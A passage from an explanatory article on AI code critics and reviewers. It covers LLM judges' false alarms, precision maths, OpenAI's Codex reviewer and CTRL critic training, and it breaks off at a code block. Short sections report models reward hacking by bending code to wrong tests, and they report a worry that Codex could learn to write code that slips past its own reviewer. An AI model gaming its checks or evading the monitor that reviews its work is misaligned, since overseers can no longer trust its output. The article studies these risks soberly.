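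The lower figures are partly due to how faults were labeled, though. In one example, a function counts the digits of a number by looping until n equals 12, when it should stop at 0. The judge wrote that the loop should continue until the number becomes 0, and a policy that acted on that comment would have fixed the bug. The answer still counted as a mismatch because the judge described the fault as missing logic, while the label was a wrong value.

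A verdict that contradicts its own explanation is harder to excuse. GPT-4o did this 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected code that its explanation described as correct. Gemini did it 147 times, mostly by passing code while describing defects in it. In those cases, a training algorithm that used only the verdict would reward the code and miss the defects that a policy could read about in the comments.

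### Running the judge's own repair

Jin and Chen's remedy uses the repair requested in the third prompt. If a judge rejects a program and offers a corrected version, a filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on additional tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description.

| Original program | Judge's repair | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Overturns the rejection |
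| Passes | Fails | Overturns the rejection |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Returns to the benchmark's tests and asks the judge again, up to twice |

The average false-alarm rate across the five models fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. The false-acceptance rate usually rose by one or two percentage points because some buggy programs passed the tests.

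This is a large improvement, but the filter relies on the benchmark's own tests, which the reference solutions should pass by design. Running those tests and ignoring the judge would have produced almost no false alarms. Some of the false alarms that remained after filtering may come from faulty tests that GPT-4o added. The study's original question was how well models judge code when no tests exist. In that setting the filter would have only the GPT-4o tests, and Jin and Chen didn't report how it performs with those alone.

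### Delulu: judges that are rarely wrong when they object

*DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, May 2026) gives a much more favourable picture. This benchmark tests whether judges can detect invented names in code. Each of its 1,951 samples is a real source file with a short gap and two ways to fill it. One is the original code, and the other is identical except for a single method, argument, variable or import that doesn't exist, such as df.remove_nulls() in a program that uses the data-analysis library pandas. Erfanian and colleagues ran both versions of every file and kept only the samples in which the original worked and the altered version failed with the expected error.

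Eight judges reviewed both versions of each sample separately. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 1.8% of the working completions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 1.2%, while GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.4 rejected between 3% and 4%. The weakest judge, GPT-4o-mini, rejected 21%. The stronger judges more often erred by accepting an invented name. Claude Opus 4.5 missed about 6% of the invented names and GPT-5.4 missed 13.5%. Imports were the hardest category for five of the eight judges, probably because spotting a fake package requires knowing which packages exist.

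Newer models can't be the main reason Delulu's results differ from Jin and Chen's. In Jin and Chen's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected between 26% and 62% of correct programs, depending on the benchmark and prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same generation, rejected only 5.9% of the working completions in Delulu.

Delulu's judge checks a few known words (the completions average about 16 tokens) for errors that can be settled definitively, such as whether pandas has a method called remove_nulls. Deciding whether a function does what an English sentence describes requires interpreting intent, which leaves room for a judge to add requirements or imagine edge cases. Delulu's judge was also told to reason in detail before giving a score, while Jin and Chen's judges were told to give the verdict first. No experiment has separated the effect of the prompt from that of the task,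 but most of the complaints in Jin and Chen's study concerned logic and requirements, which Delulu deliberately excludes.

This suggests that a critic's claim that a function doesn't exist deserves more trust than its claim that the logic is wrong. The first claim is also easier to check, since running the import takes a second.

### Why a good critic can still be wrong most of the time

In Delulu, 98% of Claude Opus 4.5's rejections were right. That precision depends on the share of completions that are wrong, which Erfanian and colleagues set at half. Bugs are usually rarer in real code, so a critic with the same skill would have lower precision there.

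Take a critic with a recall of 80% that raises false alarms on 10% of clean changes. Suppose it reviews 1,000 changes, of which one in ten has a bug. It flags 80 of the 100 buggy changes and 90 of the 900 clean ones, so 80 of its 170 flags are right, a precision of 47%. If only one change in fifty has a bug, it flags 16 of 20 buggy changes and 98 of 980 clean ones, and its precision is 14%. In general,

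precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false-alarm rate × (1 − b))

where b is the share of changes that have a bug. The table applies the formula to this critic and to three of the results above, counting any rejection of a buggy program as correct, whatever reason the judge gave.

| Judge | Recall | False alarms | Precision, half buggy | One in ten buggy | One in fifty buggy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
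| Invented example | 80% | 10% | 89% | 47% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 on Delulu | 93.8% | 1.8% | 98% | 85% | 52% |
| GPT-4o on HumanEval, verdict only | 97.6% | 26.2% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-4o on HumanEval, with repair | 100% | 73.2% | 58% | 13% | 3% |

The last row belongs to a judge that caught every bug. With one buggy change in fifty, 97% of its objections would be wrong.

When bugs are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate improves precision far more than raising recall does. If one change in fifty has a bug, the hypothetical critic's precision would rise only from 14% to 17% even if it caught every bug. To reach 80% precision at its current recall, it would have to cut its false alarms from 10% of clean changes to about 0.4%.

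The share of bad code also falls as a policy improves during training. Early on, most attempts at a hard problem fail, so a critic that rejects nearly everything is usually right. Later, more attempts are correct, and a larger share of the same critic's objections are false.

### What a policy does with wrong feedback

Hallucinated flaws would do little harm if policies ignored them. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how models respond to wrong feedback, although it used incorrect test results rather than written critiques.

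Chen and colleagues used 184 competition programming problems. Each has public tests, whose results the model can see, and hidden tests that decide whether the program is correct. For each problem, they swapped the expected outputs of two public tests and left the other tests unchanged. If the task were to double a number, the tests "3 gives 6" and "5 gives 10" would become "3 gives 10" and "5 gives 6". A correct program fails both swapped tests. The model wrote a program, saw one failing test, revised the program and repeated this for up to eight rounds.

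When some of the tests were wrong, all six models in the experiment, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved fewer problems after revising than on their first attempt, although a model with a correct program should have kept it. For most models, the biggest drop came in the first revision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse as the rounds went on, even though it improved steadily when the tests were right. GPT-5 would change its program to suit a wrong test, then often undo the change when a correct test failed next.

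The damage was usually hard to see. In most models, the most common change was what Chen and colleagues call semantic drifting, in which the model decides that it has misunderstood the problem and solves a different one. Few models hardcoded the wrong answer for a particular input. GPT-5 classified the changes, and its labels matched the researchers' on 47 of 50 examples.

Chen and colleagues call all of this a form of reward hacking. The term fits a program with hard-coded answers better than it fits the drifting, because a model that follows a test over its own reading of the problem is making an honest mistake that many programmers would also make.

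Training with reliable tests made the models more likely to act on wrong feedback. Qwen3 8B, an open model, made 229 of these wrong edits before reinforcement learning and 855 after. The number fell to 85 when Chen and colleagues added examples with swapped tests to the training data but still based the reward on the correct hidden tests. The model trained this way solved 47.7% of the problems on its first attempt and 50.5% after eight rounds of partly wrong feedback, while the version trained without such examples fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. Adding the examples also slightly lowered performance on a separate benchmark with accurate feedback, apparently because the model had become slower to accept corrections.

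Written critiques could do more or less harm than this. A failed test looks like a fact, whereas a model can check a critic's argument against the code and reject it. Many hallucinated flaws also lead to harmless edits, such as a check for an input that never occurs. But a critique can give persuasive reasons, which a bare test result lacks. Experiments with CTRL, a trained critic, measured how often critiques lead a model to break correct code. The Qwen3 result suggests a precaution when training a policy to use a critic's advice, which is to include some bad advice and reward the policy for ignoring it.

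### The people who have to read the reports

False alarms also take up the time of people who never asked for an AI review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, used to offer a bounty for reports of security flaws. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the programme closed permanently after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. HackerOne, which runs such programmes, paused another, the Internet Bug Bounty, in March 2026 because people couldn't keep up with the volume of reports.

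The 5% covers everything that people chose to send in, so it doesn't measure any model's precision. A bounty also encourages weak submissions, because a report takes the sender a few minutes and might earn money, while the maintainer has to do the work of finding out that it's wrong.

One response to hallucinated flaws is to have more AI agents review each finding before anyone sends it. Agarwal did this in a 31-day search for flaws in security libraries, compilers and other software, using agents instructed to refute each candidate. They rejected about 79% of some 171 candidates. Nobody established how many of the rejected candidates were real flaws, so the figure shows how strict the filter was but not how accurate.

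In OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the web, the reviewers agreed on a flaw that didn't exist. The supposed flaw was a Bleichenbacher padding oracle, a weakness in which a program's responses to malformed messages leak enough information for an attacker to decrypt a real one. Ten agents assigned to review the claim, including one from a more capable tier of model, unanimously confirmed it and gave it a severity score of 5.9 out of 10. Then another agent, starting without the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and tried it. The flaw wasn't there. (Agarwal's introduction puts the number of agents that endorsed the flaw at more than 80. The detailed account gives that as the number in the whole OpenSSL campaign, with ten reviewing this claim.)

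If ten reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of being fooled, all ten would be fooled about once in a thousand times. But similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so the tenth reviewer's agreement may add almost nothing to the first's. Agarwal therefore added reviewers from a different model family and required an empirical test before any security report goes out.

The agents were also unanimous in rejecting a flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library. The flaw was later confirmed as a real vulnerability and is now listed as CVE-2026-41254.

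## OpenAI's automated code reviewer in daily use

An agent exposed the false OpenSSL finding by compiling the library and trying the attack. OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT can run this kind of check during an ordinary code review. The new reviewer, which Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025, is a version of Codex, the company's coding agent, with extra training in reviewing pull requests (proposed changes that developers check before merging them into a project).

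Unlike CriticGPT, the Codex reviewer can open any file in the repository, trace what a change affects elsewhere, and run the code and its tests. It also compares the change with the author's stated purpose, according to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025). It posts its comments on the pull request, where the author can reply and ask Codex to make the edit.

### Changed lines or the whole repository

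Most earlier tools gave the model only the diff, meaning the lines that a change adds and removes, sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. This is the fastest way to review, but some bugs can't be seen there. In this invented example, a developer changes how a function looks up a user:

```diff
# users.py, the change under review
 def find_user(name):
-    return USERS.get(name)
+    return USERS[name]

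# login.py, which the change doesn't touch
 user = find_user(name)
 if user is None:
     show_signup_page()
```

The old version of find_user returned None for an unknown name, and the new one raises an error. New visitors now get a crash instead of the sign-up page, though the diff looks like harmless tidying. A reviewer with access to the repository can search for every use of the function and try logging in with an unknown name.

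To compare reviewers, OpenAI had experienced engineers rate comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 made many valuable comments but raised many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could use the repository and run code, and that training it specifically for review helped further. Because the model gained both abilities together, the result doesn't separate the effect of reading more files from that of running the code. The ratings are also uncertain because, as Trębacz said in a talk about the project, even very experienced engineers struggle to judge a comment on code they don't maintain.

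Extra context does not always improve a model's code review. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), an independent benchmark, compared eight models' comments on 100 pull requests with those of human reviewers. No model found more than 31% of the issues people had raised, and adding surrounding code to the prompt lowered every model's overall score. Even on issues that depended on the surrounding code, where context should help most, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10. But the models had no tools. A program chose the extra material and fit everything into about 2,500 tokens, whereas the Codex reviewer chooses which files to open.

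*AACR-Bench* (2026) tested models as agents, using Claude Code. When the open model Qwen-480B-Coder saw only the diff, its recall was 34% for issues visible there and 18% for issues that required knowledge of the wider repository. When it worked as an agent, its recall was 4.5% for the diff issues and 5.9% for the repository issues. So a model can find far fewer issues as an agent with tools than when it reads only the diff. OpenAI's improvement probably depends on the model and its instructions as well as on access to the files.

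### Why OpenAI chose precision over recall

Trębacz and colleagues accepted a modest loss of recall in exchange for higher precision because developers bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy, and noise is hard to avoid when few changes contain bugs. The team wants the reviewer to make comments that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) is the chance that the comment is right, and C_saved is the cost that a correct comment avoids. The author pays the cost of verification either way, and a wrong comment does further damage. A comment is worth posting when this value is above zero, which means that

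P(correct) > (C_human verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

Suppose that checking a comment takes 15 minutes and a false alarm is as bad as losing another 20. All the numbers here are invented.

| Suspected bug | Cost it would cause | Least confidence worth a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes customer data | 3,000 minutes | 1% |
| Crashes on an unusual input | 100 minutes | 29% |
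| Writes the wrong label to a log | 20 minutes | 88% |

The formula doesn't always favour precision. If a bug could delete customer data, even a weak suspicion is worth 15 minutes of someone's time. The argument for precision depends mostly on how much harm false alarms do, including lost trust. A developer who has chased five imaginary bugs may ignore the sixth comment even if it is correct.

Minor bugs will get through under this policy. So will some serious ones that the reviewer suspects but can't demonstrate, such as a timing fault that appears once in a thousand runs, a failure that depends on settings in the live system, or code that works consistently but doesn't do what its author wanted. The strictest guideline that OpenAI tried asked for "only [...] the most critical and certain breaking issues", and the word "certain" would exclude many of these. Teams can shift the balance by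 adding their own instructions to a file called AGENTS.md, so a payments team could ask for more warnings than the owner of a research notebook. (A typo in a notebook's comments is Trębacz and colleagues' own example of a problem that may not be worth mentioning even when the reviewer is right.)

When training models to write code, OpenAI makes the opposite choice and uses automated checks designed to catch as many mistakes as possible. False alarms matter less here because no developer has to read them. These checks can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the author intended. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the two as separate systems. They warn that a policy optimized too hard against an over-sensitive checker could learn to write overcautious code.

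### What the usage figures count

OpenAI's figures from late 2025 describe a heavily used product:

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Pull requests in OpenAI's internal repositories that the reviewer checks | Whether authors read the comments |
| More than 100,000 a day | Pull requests from outside OpenAI, as of October 2025 | How many contained a bug |
| 52.7% | Comments that authors addressed with a code change | Whether the comments were right |
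| Over 80% | Reactions to comments that were positive | What developers who didn't react thought |

The 52.7% figure is the most informative of these, but an author can act on a comment even when there is no bug. If the reviewer warns that a value might be None, adding a check may be quicker than proving that it never is, especially since Codex can write the check. OpenAI would count the comment as successful whether or not the value could ever be None.

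Code authors can also dismiss correct comments. Trębacz said that she had several times dismissed a comment on her own code, then spent an hour investigating and found that Codex was right. An author with less time would have left the bug in place, and the comment would have counted as a failure.

The share of accepted comments also doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. If a month's changes contain 100 bugs, one reviewer might find 5 of them and make 5 false complaints, while another finds 80 and makes 80 false complaints. If authors fix only the real bugs, both reviewers have an acceptance rate of 50%, even though the first missed 95 bugs and the second missed 20.

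Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix. This kind of evidence could show whether the reviewer prevents bugs, but they give no number or comparison group. Better code from newer models or more careful human review could have produced the same trend.

### Datadog's replay of past incidents

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, tested Codex on pull requests that had contributed to its past incidents, according to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026). Its engineers reconstructed the pull requests, had Codex review them, and asked the people responsible for each incident whether Codex's comments would have made a difference. They said yes in more than 10 cases, or roughly 22%, which implies a sample of around 50.

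All these changes had already passed review, so Codex apparently noticed some risks that the original reviewers had missed. The result is useful, but it comes from a customer story on OpenAI's own website. The engineers already knew what had gone wrong, so even a vague warning could have seemed prescient to them. The story doesn't include how many other comments Codex made on the same changes, or how many false alarms it raised on harmless ones.

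The 22% is also not an estimate of Codex's overall recall, because bugs that one review has already missed are probably harder to find than average. Even if the engineers' judgements are correct, Codex's comments would not have helped with 78% of the incidents.

### Codex reviewing code written by Codex

The model that writes code for Codex users is the same underlying model that reviews it, so the two may share blind spots.

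The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud service. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" on Codex's code. The figures are close, but they can't show whether Codex and the reviewer tend to miss the same bugs, because a bug that both miss never produces a comment.

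In another, more informative experiment, OpenAI collected issues in its own code that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed, then varied how many tokens the new reviewer could use to look for them. Even with a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious issues. This supports the idea that checking code can take fewer tokens than writing it. But the reviewer consistently found more of the known issues in human-written code than in Codex's, and its performance fell more on Codex's code when it had fewer tokens.

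This doesn't prove a shared blind spot, because Codex's bugs may be subtler or the two sets of code may differ in other ways. The test could also understate the problem, since a bug that every generation of the model misses would never have been in the test set.

Adding a reviewer from another company can catch more errors than having the same model review twice. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. A fresh session of Claude and a session of GPT-5.4 did about equally well on a score that combines precision and recall, but they found partly different errors. One review from each model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude.

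However, the pair of different models didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 rather than from mixing models. Song also excluded one batch of Claude's reviews because its origin was uncertain, and the remaining Claude records lack the raw output. The experiment is a reason to try a second model, but it doesn't establish that the benefit comes from the reviewer's independence from the writer.

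Trębacz and colleagues also worry that Codex could learn to write code that gets past its own reviewer. In later experiments, policies exploited judges in this way during training. OpenAI has no direct test for it in Codex, so the team tracks how often the reviewer finds actionable issues in Codex's code and in human code. If the reviewer began commenting less often on Codex's code, the code might have fewer bugs, or the reviewer might be missing more of them. Telling these apart would require a check outside the Codex family, such as human audits of changes that passed without comment.

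### Independent measurements on GitHub

Three studies from 2026 examine how developers respond to AI reviewers in public projects. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, analysed 54,713 comments by Codex and two competitors, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied replies to CodeRabbit, a widely used review service. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, compared AI and human reviewers across 300 projects. Their headline rates run from 17% to 73%, mainly because they count different things:

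| Study | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the comment as resolved | Codex 54.8%, Cursor 67.2%, Copilot 72.9% |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer's reply accepts the comment | CodeRabbit 36.4% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The reviewer's suggested code ends up in the project | AI 16.6%, humans 56.5% |

Codex's 54.8% resolution rate is close to OpenAI's 52.7% but doesn't necessarily confirm it, because developers can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code. Some also change the code without marking the comment as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found 114 in which the developer had accepted the point. In another 112 the developer explained that the code was intentional, and in 67 that the reviewer was wrong. Codex's rate is lower than Copilot's, perhaps partly because they comment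 on different things. Nearly 89% of Codex's resolved comments concerned functional defects, while many of Copilot's were about documentation or alternative ways to write the code.

CodeRabbit's figures are harder to generalise. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments that Lin and colleagues studied, but the sample includes only comments that received a reply, about 31,000 out of 333,000. It leaves out cases where developers silently fixed a bug or ignored a bad suggestion. Within the sample, developers rejected 35.8% of comments about functional problems as invalid, compared with 25.1% of those about maintainability. This fits the laboratory finding that AI judges often misclassify the logic of correct code as wrong.

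Of the three studies, the one by Zhong and colleagues uses the strictest measure and is the only one with a human baseline. The AI reviewers made 88,011 specific code suggestions and the humans made 25,673. Developers adopted about 14,500 from each group, leaving about 73,000 AI suggestions and 11,000 human ones unadopted. Adopted AI suggestions also increased the size and complexity of the code more than adopted human suggestions did. Codex was not among the seven agents that the study analysed separately, and the data end in November 2025, so newer reviewers may do better.

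### When nobody else reviews the code

OpenAI recommends Codex as an additional reviewer, not a replacement for human review. Trębacz said that people were nonetheless starting to rely on it as their means of verification, and might assume that code is safe to deploy once Codex approves it. A reviewer tuned for precision makes this mistake easier, because it doesn't report possible problems that it can't confirm.

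*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular GitHub repositories and found that 84% had either no recorded review or reviews only by AI agents. The share that no person checked is probably smaller, because some maintainers will have read the code without leaving a comment. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) use the term "closed-loop AI review" for cases where AI agents both contribute the code and review it, and Codex does both on GitHub.

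## CTRL: training a critic on whether its advice produces working code

A model's review of its own answer helps only if it adds something the first attempt lacked, and in early experiments it usually didn't. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer questions, criticise their own answers and answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0%.

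Some earlier studies had reported large gains from the same procedure, but Huang and colleagues found that these studies had used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. GPT-3.5 reached 84.3% with the key. Without it, the model couldn't identify which answers needed fixing, so it changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones.

### Does self-correction work in 2026?

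The effect of a model revising its own answer depends a lot on the task. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models and found that a second pass lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a short text. Accuracy fell in only 10 of 28 cases on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Prompts and settings varied between models, so these counts are a rough guide.

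In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found clearer gains where answers are easy to check. SAT puzzles ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to verify. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy on these puzzles rose from 78.6% to 92.7% after it corrected itself, and no model spoiled more than 2.1% of its answers. On reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, the share of spoiled answers reached 13%. The study didn't cover writing code.

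Reading code for bugs is harder than checking a SAT solution, but a system can also run the code and show the model the result. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), all seven models solved more programming problems when they revised their code after seeing error messages. Reasoning models may have less to gain because they already check and revise their work before answering. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), whose tests include code generation, found only limited improvement in these models.

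Part of any gain may come simply from having another try. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, separated the two effects using three very small code models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters). He took 290 cases in which none of a model's first eight programs had passed the visible tests, and gave the model four more attempts under each of several conditions:

| What the model saw before trying again | Cases solved, of 290 |
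|---|---|
| Its failed code | 8 |
| Its failed code and generic filler text | 11 |
| Its failed code and facts from running it | 26 |
| Only the problem, as if for the first time | 26 |

These models did worse when shown the failed code than when starting afresh, and adding information from running the code only made up the loss. Larger models probably use such information better, but any critique-and-revision system should still be compared with fresh attempts. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, reports that self-repair often brings only modest gains over fresh attempts, and sometimes none, when both produce the same number of programs. It identifies the quality of the feedback as the bottleneck.

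### Stage one: critiques written with the test results in view

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the feedback by training a separate critic to give advice that leads another model to a working program. They called the method CTRL, short for Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning. Once trained, the critic reads the problem and the code but doesn't run anything.

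The critic and the policy (which the paper calls the generator) both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Training changed only the critic's weights. Each critique contains an analysis of the program, suggestions for improving it and a verdict of correct or incorrect. In multi-round runs, the system stops once the critic labels the program correct.

The training data came from 18,820 competition problems with tests. In the first stage, the policy wrote a program for each problem, the system ran the tests, and the untrained critic received a hint based on the result:

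| Test result | Hint to the critic |
|---|---|
| All tests pass | The program is correct, so keep the feedback short and positive |
| All tests fail | The program is entirely wrong, so recommend a fresh start |
| Some tests pass | A failing input, with the expected and actual output |
| The program crashes | The code that crashed and the error message |

Xie and colleagues instructed the critic not to mention the hint and discarded critiques that did. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the critic to write the same critiques from the problem and the code alone. This is a form of distillation in which the teacher is the same model with extra information.

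Test results helped the policy more when a critic first turned them into a critique, even though the critic was untrained. On CodeContests, a benchmark of hard competition problems, the policy solved 7.88% of problems on its first attempt, 8.97% after revising with the raw test results, and 11.76% after revising with the critique based on those results.

### Stage two: rewarding critiques for the revisions they lead to

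The second stage used GRPO. For each program, the critic wrote eight critiques. The policy revised the program once in response to each critique, and the critique earned a reward of 1 if the revision passed every test and 0 if it didn't.

If the original program is wrong and two of the eight critiques lead to a passing revision, the average reward is 0.25. Those two critiques have an advantage of +1.73, and the other six have −0.58. If the original program already works and seven of the eight revisions still pass, the critique that led to the failing revision has an advantage of −2.65. Training therefore discourages advice that damages correct code, even though the reward contains no separate penalty for it.

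Comparing critiques of the same program also removes credit for some gains unrelated to the advice. If the policy usually fixes a program on its second try whatever the critic writes, all eight revisions pass and no critique gets credit. A critique's score still depends partly on luck, since each critique gets only one revision.

Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, the method that McAleese and colleagues used for CriticGPT. PPO trains a second network to estimate, while the critic is still writing, how much reward the finished critique will earn. CriticGPT's reward came from a model that read the critique itself, but CTRL's also depends on what another model does with it. That model may ignore good advice or fix the bug despite bad advice. The estimates were noisy and unstable, so the team switched to GRPO, which doesn't need them.

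PPO may still be able to train such a critic. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared several training methods on maths problems, and a PPO-based method scored within 2.4 percentage points of CTRL's method on all three main benchmarks.

### Repaired and spoiled programs

A revision can repair a wrong program or spoil a correct one, so

solved after revision = solved at first + repaired − spoiled

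On CodeContests, one round of revision gave these results, as percentages of all attempts:

| Source of the critique | Solved at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder (self-critique) | 7.88 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| GPT-4o | 7.88 | 4.85 | 2.06 | 10.67 |
| CTRL after stage one | 7.88 | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| CTRL after stage two | 7.88 | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |

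(The stage-one row is off by 0.01 because of rounding. The paper describes the repaired and spoiled figures as fractions of the initially wrong and initially correct programs, but the sums only work if they are fractions of all programs.)

Self-critique and the stage-one critic both reached 8.36%. The stage-one critic led to more repairs, but the policy also broke enough working programs to cancel out the extra repairs, possibly because this critic had learned to write as if it had the test results when it no longer did.

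GPT-4o's critiques led to slightly more repairs than the finished CTRL critic's. CTRL did better overall only because the policy broke less than half as many working programs when following its advice.

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 165 problems with five attempts at each, or 825 programs, of which 65 worked at first. On that reading, the policy broke 15 of the 65 after self-critique, 25 after critiques from the stage-one critic and 7 after critiques from the finished critic. The table's 3.03% for the stage-one critic is a share of all 825 programs, which makes it easy to miss that the policy broke more than a third of the working ones after following its advice. Differences of a few programs mean little because the counts are small and five attempts at the same problem aren't independent.

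### How spoiling limits repeated revision

With more rounds, the policy can spoil programs that it repaired earlier. Xie and colleagues model this as a chain with two states, correct and wrong. If p is the share of programs that are correct now, the share after another round is

p_next = k × p + r × (1 − p)

where k is the chance that a correct program stays correct and r is the chance that a wrong one becomes correct. Their simulations start at 10% correct and include a "weak" critic, with k = 0.7 and r = 0.15, and a "strong" one, with k = 0.9 and r = 0.3. Applying the formula repeatedly gives:

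| Rounds of revision | Weak critic | Strong critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 36% |
| 2 | 26.3% | 51.6% |
| 5 | 32.2% | 69.9% |
| Long run | 33.3% | 75% |

(The paper's simulations also include a classifier that picks the best program from all the rounds. The table follows only the latest version.)

Accuracy levels off at r / (r + 1 − k), where each round repairs as many programs as it breaks. This limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so a policy that gets 50% right on its own would fall to 42.5% after one round with the weak critic and eventually to 33%.

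The long-run level depends only on the ratio of the repair rate to the spoil rate. For the weak critic, doubling the repair rate or halving the spoil rate would raise it from 33% to 50%. After one round starting from 10%, though, doubling the repair rate would add 13.5 points, while halving the spoil rate would add only 1.5. A one-round evaluation on hard problems is therefore a poor measure of how much damage a critic would do over many rounds.

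Real revisions don't follow the chain exactly. With CTRL's first-round rates, the formula predicts 22% correct on CodeContests after five rounds, but the measured result was 16.2%. The chain treats all wrong programs as equally easy to repair, but the policy probably fixes the easy ones first, so later rounds help less. For self-critique, the formula predicts 9.3% and the measured result was 9.2%, since there was little improvement to slow down.

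### Five rounds, GPT-4o and easier problems

Xie and colleagues ran up to five rounds on CodeContests, LiveCodeBench (recent competition problems) and MBPP+ (basic programming tasks). The table gives the percentage of problems solved before any critique and after five rounds with each critic.

| Policy | Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | None | 7.9 | 30.5 | 77.8 |
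| Qwen2.5-Coder | Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 9.2 | 29.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | GPT-4o | 12.5 | 32.9 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | CTRL | 16.2 | 33.4 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | None | 20.6 | 32.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 19.5 | 35.5 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 20.6 | 35.2 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o | CTRL | 25.5 | 34.1 | 77.9 |

The paper's abstract reports a relative improvement of up to 106.1%, which comes from CodeContests, where CTRL raised a low score of 7.88% to 16.24%. On LiveCodeBench, the same policy gained about three percentage points, nearly all in the first round.

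On MBPP+ there was almost no gain. Zhang derives a formula that shows why a high starting score makes improvement difficult:

change = (1 − start) × repair rate − start × spoil rate

Qwen2.5-Coder starts at 77.8% on MBPP+, or 3.5 correct programs for every wrong one, so revision raises the score only if it fixes wrong programs at more than 3.5 times the rate at which it breaks correct ones. Five rounds with GPT-4o as the critic lowered the score by more than three points. CTRL's main achievement on this benchmark was to break few correct programs.

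The results with GPT-4o as the policy are the most relevant to oversight, because developers would like smaller critics to supervise stronger models. CTRL was trained only with Qwen2.5-Coder as the policy, yet its advice raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests by nearly five points, while advice from the untrained Qwen model lowered it by one. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o did better with either untrained critic than with CTRL. GPT-4o's first attempts were clearly better than Qwen2.5-Coder's only on CodeContests, and about as good on the other benchmarks. So the evidence that a weaker critic can help a stronger policy comes mainly from CodeContests.

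Five rounds of critique and revision can take up to eleven model outputs: a first program, five critiques and five revisions. The experiments compare CTRL with other critics, but not with spending the same amount of computation on fresh programs, the best of which could be picked using CTRL's own verdicts. In the Critique-RL study, adding a critique and a revision to each attempt beat taking the most common answer from three times as many attempts. However, that result comes from a differently trained critic and from maths, where, unlike in programming, answers are easy to put to a vote.

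CTRL's advice also produced slower programs. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of revisions timed out after one round with CTRL, compared with 10.5% of first attempts and 8.9% of revisions with GPT-4o as the critic. Xie and colleagues suggest that CTRL leads the policy to write more comprehensive solutions. Revisions made with CTRL do differ more from the original than those made after self-critique, averaging 0.31 rather than 0.48 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

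### A useful critique isn't always a true one

One of the paper's sample critiques shows how advice can work even when the diagnosis is partly wrong. The problem is to count the substrings of a string of zeros and ones that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. Condensed, the policy's program was

```python
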